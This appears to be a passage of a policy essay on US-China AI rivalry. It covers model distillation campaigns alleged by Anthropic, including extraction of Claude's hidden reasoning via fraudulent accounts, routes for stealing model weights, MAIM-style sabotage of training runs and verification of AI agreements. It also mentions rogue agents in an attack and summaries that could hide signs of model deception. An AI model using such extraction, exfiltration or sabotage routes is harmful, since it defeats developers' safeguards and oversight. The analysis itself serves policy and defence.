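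These explanations imply different outcomes for 2027. If companies held off buying the H200 because they could rent better chips abroad, their demand for it should now increase, and BIS will have to decide whether to allow sales to China of some of the compute it has just restricted abroad. If Beijing was holding them back, it may continue to do so and accept slower AI progress in order to build a domestic chip industry. In that case, China's own policy causes part of the delay that Americans attribute to export controls.

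### Learning from American models

Distillation lets a developer benefit from American chips without having any, by training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. The student learns more if it is also trained on the reasoning the teacher writes out before answering. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method was attractive because a team could reuse a good answer from one expensive query many times.

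Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, recruitment notices and other documents, and NDTV published the results. In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve an Alibaba model. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 to generate training material in other languages. Reuters concluded that distillation had moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for factories, but they contain no instruction to companies to distil American models.

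The experiments in these papers are tiny compared with the activity Anthropic says it found on its own systems. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its September report gives much larger figures. The last column below shows each count divided by the number of days it covers.

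| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, at least | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The exchanges total about 190 million, and Alibaba accounts for four-fifths of them. DeepSeek's count looks small only because it covers two weeks. The figures do not measure how much training material each company obtained. Z.AI, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected, according to Anthropic. The figures are also accusations by Anthropic, which competes with these companies and campaigns for tighter controls, and outsiders cannot check how it attributed the accounts.

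According to Anthropic, the companies reached Claude through resellers, who opened thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards. To protect Claude's reasoning, Anthropic had been sending users a coded reference instead of the full text. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly saved the reference and got Claude to turn it back into the original reasoning in a new session.

### What distillation can transfer

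A student model can learn particular skills from its teacher, such as a way of working through a coding problem, but not everything the teacher knows. Its developer still needs chips to pretrain a model good enough to learn from the answers. Bessent put this more bluntly on 8 September, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026): "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." He is right that copying alone cannot put China in front, but the companies that distil also do their own research. Anyone who believes China can never get ahead has less reason to fear that a short American pause would lose the race.

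Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, but it doesn't transfer the teacher's safeguards. In Anthropic's own research, distilled reasoning could improve a student's dangerous abilities in biology and hacking even when the copied exchanges contained little about either subject. If that is correct, distillation spreads dangerous abilities without the safeguards, which is a better reason to oppose it than the loss of American sales.

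People close to the dispute disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. In their September advisory, the American security agencies sided with the official, writing that distillation campaigns formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' strategy, as CyberScoop reports. Moonshot denies that the improvements in Kimi K3 came from distillation and credits changes to the model's design.

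The delay to GLM-5.5 is some evidence against the companies, because better defences could hardly have delayed a model that didn't depend on distillation. It doesn't show how much distillation contributed, and Z.AI is only one developer. IFP's estimate of 6.5 months is still the best available figure, but better Chinese engineering could account for some of it.

### A neutral technique or theft

China's commerce ministry maintains that distillation is common practice everywhere. In a statement printed in Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, the ministry says that American companies have extensively distilled Chinese models and that American user agreements contain "overly broad geographic restrictions". In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) report that Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime,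 accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder".

The ministry is right that the technique is ordinary. Anthropic itself calls it legitimate, and laboratories use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. But Chinese companies publish their models for others to use, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing systems. Breaking a contract is not the same as theft, though using stolen payment cards is a crime almost anywhere. The charge of double standards is more convincing on copyright. Fortune (2026) notes that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its models.

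NDTV reports that Chinese officials told the Commerce Department at a July meeting in Chengdu that they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, but made no commitments. Chinese developers have since asked their own regulator what separates ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection.

The American government has so far mostly issued warnings. In an April memo, the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), and the State Department told its diplomats to raise the subject with other governments, as TechRadar reports. The September advisory said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but did not say it had ordered them. Just Security published a proposal to respond in stages with existing legal powers. China has promised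 "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acts against its companies on these grounds, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

The companies have done more. Anthropic now summarises Claude's reasoning, blocks requests that look like attempts to extract it, and asks suspicious users to prove their identity. But distillers can switch to other models. Anthropic says that Z.AI gave up on Anthropic's Fable model because of its cyber safeguards and moved to an older Claude model and to another American laboratory's best model. Moonshot has turned to models from Google and Meta, according to GSMinfo. A defence that only some American laboratories adopt will therefore slow Chinese developers much less than the first company's figures suggest. This is one safety measure that the laboratories have a commercial reason to adopt together.

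### Stealing the model itself

A spy who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, gets everything that distillation leaves out. The thief does not have to train the model and can remove its safeguards. A single theft could erase the American lead for that model regardless of BIS's chip controls, although the thief would still need compute to run it and to build a successor.

The weights of even a very large model fit on a few ordinary disks. A model with three trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up three terabytes, which someone could steal over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in under seven hours. If the developer limits all outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to one megabyte per second, the theft takes 35 days and is much easier to notice. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025, but said its security standard at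 the time was not meant to stop a state that specifically targeted the company.

Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from bribing staff to planting flaws in hardware. They defined five levels of security, the highest of which should defeat most operations by the most capable states. They thought no company could reach that level soon without government help.

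The best-documented theft from an American AI developer was of files describing Google's AI chips and the systems that connect them, not model weights. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios. A jury convicted him in January 2026. A developer might not even notice a competent theft of weights, and the public might never learn of it. OpenAI was slow to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, which is reason to doubt that it would quickly notice a careful intruder.

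Security at AI laboratories deserves more attention than it gets in the debate over chips. It protects the lead without depriving China of anything it already had, and it helps contain a model that behaves badly.

### Self-reliance and hostility

Critics argue that the controls push China to build an industry that will eventually make the controls useless. A column in the Hindustan Times says that letting Chinese developers rent American chips abroad was a deliberate trade-off that drew their business away from Chinese chip factories and let the United States watch what they did. The November rule sends that business back to Chinese factories. Zhang Yi of the research firm iiMedia told AFP that the curbs would speed up the adoption of domestic chips and that the change would become "irreversible".

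The usual reply is that China wanted self-reliance in chips regardless of the controls. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, eight years before the first broad American controls on AI chips. Its lukewarm response to the H200 chip also suggests that it will keep pursuing self-reliance even when the United States is willing to sell.

Both sides have a point. The Chinese government had long wanted domestic chips, but Chinese companies preferred Nvidia's, which were better and came with software their engineers already knew. The controls gave the companies a reason to want domestic chips too. Huawei now gets orders, money and help fixing its software from the developers best able to provide it.

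However, more demand can't quickly produce more chips as long as Chinese factories lack the best chipmaking machines. Controls on those machines directly limit what Huawei can make, so this objection applies much less to them than to controls on chips. The choice also depends on when advanced AI arrives. If it comes within two or three years, delaying China now may be worth a stronger Huawei in 2032. If it takes 15 years, the United States may have given up its influence over Chinese computing for a delay that no longer matters. Chan expects the gap to widen at first and China to become less vulnerable later, which is compatible with either conclusion.

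The controls may also make China more hostile. The American Conservative's *U.S. Hawks Seek to Escalate Across Multiple Fronts* describes the recent shift in U.S. policy as "deeply hostile to China" and predicts that Xi will see it that way. China's commerce ministry already accuses the United States of seeking a monopoly on computing power. In the race models, fear of a hostile rival can cancel the safety benefit of a longer lead because it makes the follower more willing to take risks. So far China has kept talking, perhaps because Beijing does not yet believe that the controls will decide the race. The ministry statement that threatened countermeasures also offered discussions on AI.

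### Where the extra time went

There is little sign that anyone has used a longer lead over China to be more careful, although supporters of export controls often say it would let American developers do so. OpenAI did not say that the controls had given it time for its pauses in 2026, and the government did not ask for more time to examine new models when it tightened the chip rules in November.

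Amodei is the main exception, since he wants the controls partly so that democracies can slow down without falling behind. But his company still competes to improve its models with OpenAI and Google, which the controls don't restrict. If Asian data centres replace their Chinese customers with American ones, these companies will have more compute as well as more time. They could use the extra compute for monitoring or to train the next model sooner.

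The defences against distillation may make some safety work harder. Researchers outside the laboratories read a model's reasoning to look for signs of deception, and a summary of that reasoning may leave those signs out. Companies could give trusted researchers the full text, but each exception would create another route for theft.

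## Deterrence and agreement as alternatives to racing

Export controls can slow China down, but the US and Chinese governments still have a reason to hurry as long as each believes the other could use a lead in AI to dominate it. That reason would weaken if a bid for dominance were likely to fail, or if the two governments could agree on limits and verify each other's compliance.

### The threat of sabotage

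Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that other great powers would not let a country's bid for superintelligence succeed. A state that saw its rival getting close would threaten to sabotage the project. It could start with covert interference in a training run, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres or power stations. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If the standoff holds, a lead of several months gives neither country a decisive advantage, and both can go more slowly.

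MAIM is partly a prediction, based on the view that governments already have these motives. It is also a recommendation that governments make the standoff safer by telling each other what they would not tolerate, escalating in small steps and allowing inspections. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) even advises governments not to protect their AI projects so heavily that a rival would see it as a drastic escalation.

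The resemblance to nuclear deterrence is limited. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a formula for the nuclear case, in which a first strike is worth attempting only if the prize is greater than

(I + (1 - p)D)/p

Here p is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage the enemy does in return if the strike fails, and I is the attacker's loss from launching the strike. If I is 1, D is 100 and p is 0.1, the prize must be worth more than 910 to justify a strike. Doubling D raises that threshold to 1,810, so more destructive weapons make an attack less attractive. D has no such effect in the paper's model of an AI race.

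MAIM relies on a different penalty, the loss of the project. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that this may not deter anyone, since a state that gives up its project loses it too. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a determined rival. The rival would have to divert money from research to protecting its data centres, it might choose less dangerous methods, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable argument that threats would slow a rival, but a weaker argument that they would make it stop.

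### Finding and disabling a project

A state can't sabotage a project it doesn't know about. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that developers might hide data centres underground or spread the work over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and too hot to bury easily, and that a capable state can easily spy on most laboratories.

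They are probably right about the buildings, at least for now. Finding out what is happening inside one is harder. The same chips can serve millions of customers or train a dangerous model, and Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a foreign government could judge how capable the model was. Even developers struggle to judge this, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack, and a Chinese intelligence officer would have less information than they do.

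The saboteur also has to do enough damage. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from MIRI, a Californian research institute that favours halting frontier development, gives reasons to doubt that this is possible. Developers watch a training run closely, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached. AI chips are spread over many sites and operators, some of whom could switch off the power when an attack began. In the war games the essay describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but both carried on, more slowly. The essay notes that this is a small sample.

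Hendrycks and Khoja think a state could do more by attacking the supply chain for AI chips, which they say a powerful country could block for months or years. Delaney suggests in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China could also sabotage an American model without destroying anything. It could plant malicious code in the model, or merely claim to have done so, which might stop the Pentagon from trusting the model with anything important.

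A delay may also matter more than MIRI suggests. If the American lead is seven months, sabotage that set the leading American laboratories back by seven months would cancel it. The United States could slow China in the same way, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see slowing both sides as an advantage of deterrence over racing. They worry that better security could make covert sabotage and cyberattacks impossible, leaving missiles as the only credible threat.

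Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should oppose giving AI laboratories the highest level of protection, so that rivals can see what they are doing and interfere without using force. But a laboratory that Chinese spies can enter may also lose its models to criminals or a smaller state, and then nobody could deter everyone who might use them. That seems a large risk to take to keep the leading projects vulnerable.

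### Red lines and the risk of war

Deterrence also needs a red line, an action that both sides know will bring a response. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing it at fully automated AI research, in which many AI systems design their successors without human help. This is a sensible choice because such research is the development most likely to turn a small lead into a decisive one.

But no single event marks the start of fully automated research. Laboratories already use AI for much of their coding, and they can automate the rest one task at a time. Wildeford and Delaney call this salami slicing, because no single step is large enough to justify an attack. MIRI adds that a government that waits until automated researchers start work would have almost no time to respond. MIRI would prefer a much earlier line, such as making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres.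 That line would be easier to monitor, but both countries crossed it years ago, and they would have to give up a great deal of ordinary AI to reverse that.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act, and that a vague line can deter. American generals, for example, have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have never defined "sufficiently", and nobody has knocked out the American power grid. This example gives the argument limited support, because everyone would recognise an attack on the power grid as hostile, whereas training a better model is normal business and China's response would look like the attack.

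Wildeford and Delaney cite the same American threat as an argument against MAIM. If Washington might respond to a serious cyberattack with nuclear weapons, Chinese leaders would risk nuclear war by trying to disable an American AI project. They might prefer to risk American domination, which is less certain and further away. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a race to superintelligence creates this danger whether or not anyone adopts their proposals, and that agreed steps of escalation are safer than improvised ones. Their answer holds if both governments already believe that superintelligence would be decisive. But if China's leaders don't believe this, persuading them to adopt MAIM would give them a new motive to attack.

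Delaney has put numbers on the argument, taking the United States as the leader. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 per cent chance that China will then act, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States will then back down. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. He counts China as acting only if its attacks delay American AI by at least six months, so his estimates also imply a 42 per cent chance of attacks on that scale, and a 17 per cent chance that such attacks occur and the United States does not back down. The numbers are one researcher's guesses, but anyone who finds them plausible should hesitate to rely on sabotage for stability.

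Other writers prefer to reduce the motive for an attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurances and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that the United States might keep its rivals from attacking by making them somewhat more confident that it would not trample on them, even without convincing them that they are completely safe. In the race model, lower hostility also lets the leader take more precautions.

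A country with overwhelming power can break its earlier promises. Delaney mentions one possible remedy, which is for the rules governing an American model to forbid it from helping to overthrow foreign governments or to build a successor that would. Chinese leaders would need to be sure that nobody could secretly remove the rule, so even this remedy would require some kind of inspection.

### What inspectors would have to check

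An agreement would ideally ban dangerous AI and allow everything else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers this impossible at present because nobody understands the dangers well enough to define them. It proposes checking for large training runs instead. Inspectors would first locate a country's AI chips and exclude those that could not support a large run, like the ones in personal computers. They would then verify that nobody was using the remaining chips for a forbidden run.

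The table sets out the main things an inspector would need to know.

| What to check | How | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips a country has | Sales and production records from the few companies that make them | Smuggled chips, and chips sold before the agreement |
| Where they are | Satellite images, electricity use, visits and signal timing | Small or disguised sites |
| Whether thousands of them work together | Inspection of cables, or devices that measure traffic between machines | Training methods that need less communication |
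| What they are computing | Records kept by the chips, or a rerun of part of the work | Protecting commercial and military secrets |
| Whether anyone is hiding a project | Interviews, whistleblowers and spying | Fear of punishment in both countries |

Signal timing is one way to locate a chip. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if a chip answers a trusted server within 10 milliseconds, it can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. Its owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the answer, but can't make it seem nearer. The chip also needs a secret key that nobody can copy to another machine.

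In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, described a way to check what chips are doing. Each chip would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model it was training. The developer would later give an account of the whole run to inspectors, who could repeat small parts of it to see whether the fingerprints matched. Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of chips. If a forbidden run used 1 per cent of a country's chips, a random sample of 500 would include at least one of them more than 99 per cent of the time. If it used 0.1 per cent, the chance would fall to about 39 per cent.

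However, inspectors can't sample chips they don't know exist. Smugglers have already taken many chips into China, so any register would start with large gaps. The register would also have to include Huawei's growing chip output, so inspectors would need access to China's factories as well as its data centres.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six overlapping layers of verification, so that a cheat would have to defeat them all. They include security features inside the chips, monitoring devices that inspectors attach to the chips, and methods that rely on people, such as protection for whistleblowers. The paper concludes that governments could eventually use this combination to verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but engineers have yet to build or properly test many of the tools. An agreement signed in 2027 would have to rely mostly on cruder methods,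 such as visits, power meters and seals on machines that are supposed to be switched off.

Better training methods would also make any fixed limit outdated. At the rate of improvement Epoch AI estimated in 2024, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 440 in three years, which would be much easier to hide. The two countries would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would bring more ordinary companies under inspection. A limit on training runs would also not cover improvements that developers make to a finished model.

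In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI are often the same, so inspectors would have to see both military and business secrets. Vaynman and Volpe suggest a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example with separate hardware or digital watermarks. Companies would join to win government contracts and keep access to large markets. This might work for battlefield software, but it would do little about a commercial laboratory that builds superintelligence for civilian customers, because the danger is that such a system could later become a weapon.

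### Contain and verify

Steven Adler, who worked on preparing for AGI at OpenAI, calls his approach "contain and verify" and argues that the United States would need verification even if it won the race. Suppose the United States builds a safe and powerful AI first, and China later builds one that can disrupt American nuclear command systems a small percentage of the time. Even if the American AI were better at disrupting Chinese command systems, that would not protect the United States. Washington therefore needs China never to reach certain capabilities, and needs to know that China has stopped trying.

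Containment would begin with measures like chip controls, which delay China and give Washington something to offer in negotiations. Verification would show whether China had given up the forbidden work. Adler thinks researchers have neglected methods for confirming that a country is not building something, and he wants much more investment in them. He also wants both countries to strengthen their defences, so that a violation would do less damage.

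The proposal is difficult because China has the same interest in containing the United States. Adler accepts that China might yield only to a dominant American lead, which the United States may never have. If the limits bind both countries, the United States has to give up capabilities that many of its officials regard as the point of winning. Research on verification is useful whether the goal is to win the race or to call it off, because an inspector who can confirm that China has accepted one-sided limits can also confirm a mutual halt.

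### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. On 16 November that year, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. This statement of principle didn't provide for inspections or cover AI that advises the people who make the decision.

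Donald Trump and Xi went further in some respects at their September 2026 summit in Washington. Their officials had discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before, in talks that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described as "candid, in-depth and constructive". At the summit, the leaders agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for AI incidents. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but the summit produced no major breakthroughs. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports that Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway".

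The incident channel would be most useful in a case like the Hugging Face attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how either government could assure the other that rogue agents in its infrastructure were not a deliberate attack. A quick message might help if the other side believed it. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each government would have to tell the other. A stolen model, an AI-assisted intrusion and a market crash could all count.

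A channel also works only if the other side answers. After an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary. And a government can pass on only what it knows. If OpenAI needs a week to recognise its own agents, the White House may truthfully tell Beijing throughout that week that it doesn't know what happened. Prompt reporting by companies to their own governments may matter as much as the channel between those governments.

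The White House said that the dialogue's next meeting would take place by November. In a speech on 10 November, reproduced in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue and the two sides to exchange advice on testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is unclear whether the dialogue itself has met. By early December there seemed to be no public report of a separate session.

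After the Shenzhen talks, Trump said that he and Xi thought it would be good to have safeguards "at least on a minimal basis". Asked what that meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Vladimir Putin, who joined them for a three-way meeting, described a general agreement that some uses of AI needed attention to prevent security threats. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report that Trump said both he and Xi wanted regulations. Trump also declared his opposition to global regulation that week. He may see no conflict between that position and a bargain with Xi, but he hasn't explained what the bargain would contain.

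Bessent announced the most specific result the next day, when he told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this appears in no written statement from the talks. The Chinese account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) is more general. Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump their countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control". Xi had already said this in public in July.

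The Shenzhen understanding is broader than the Lima statement because it covers conventional operations, but it is weaker in almost every other way. Biden and Xi put the Lima statement in writing, and it concerned one clearly identifiable decision. Bessent's version is his recollection of a conversation in which nobody seems to have defined "major". Being "involved" is also a lower standard than having "control", because an officer who approves a list of 200 targets in a minute is involved in the decision even though the machine has effectively made it.

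### Cheating and catching up

Sceptics expect China to use an agreement to catch up. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, argues that China knows it is behind in models and chips, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up. The institute compares this with Germany's behaviour under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's in nuclear arms control. It also considers arms control the wrong tool for AI, because inspectors can count missiles, but AI is a general technology whose strength depends on a country's whole industrial base.

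The Soviet record supports the warning, and it also shows what kind of violation inspectors might catch. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned biological weapons but had no inspections, and then built an enormous secret programme to make them. Western governments did not understand its scale until a senior scientist defected in 1989. The Soviet Union also built a giant radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke a treaty on missile defence. American satellites spotted it in 1983, years before it could have been finished, and Moscow eventually admitted the violation. A data centre with 100,000 chips, like the radar, would probably be easier to detect than a small team improving a training method.

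If the United States and China stopped large training runs on the same day, the United States would keep its better models. If they instead agreed on a ceiling, China could catch up without cheating by improving until it reached that ceiling. People who value the American lead for its own sake will reject a ceiling, but it should be much more attractive to those who mainly fear that China will reach a decisive capability first, provided that inspectors can tell when a country exceeds the limit.

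Some limits need much less trust, because each country would benefit from following them even if the other did not. Neither government wants its own AI agents attacking hospitals, or its models helping a terrorist make a virus. Military commanders want their weapons to obey orders, even if the enemy's weapons do not. The two governments can share methods of testing for these problems without either giving up much advantage, though a test for dangerous abilities could also reveal how to build them.

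Human involvement is partly a competitive matter, although Bessent said the Shenzhen understanding on it had "nothing to do with competition", The Straits Times reported. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to make decisions faster than its enemies can, and the Pentagon wants the same. In a fast enough battle, the side that waits for a person to decide may lose, and commanders under pressure may start approving whatever the machine recommends. Liao wants the governments to specify, before that happens, which decisions humans must make.

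A limit on large training runs or automated research would reduce the pressure to rush far more, but a country that secretly broke it could gain the lead the other feared. Each country's inspectors would therefore need access to the other's data centres. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".
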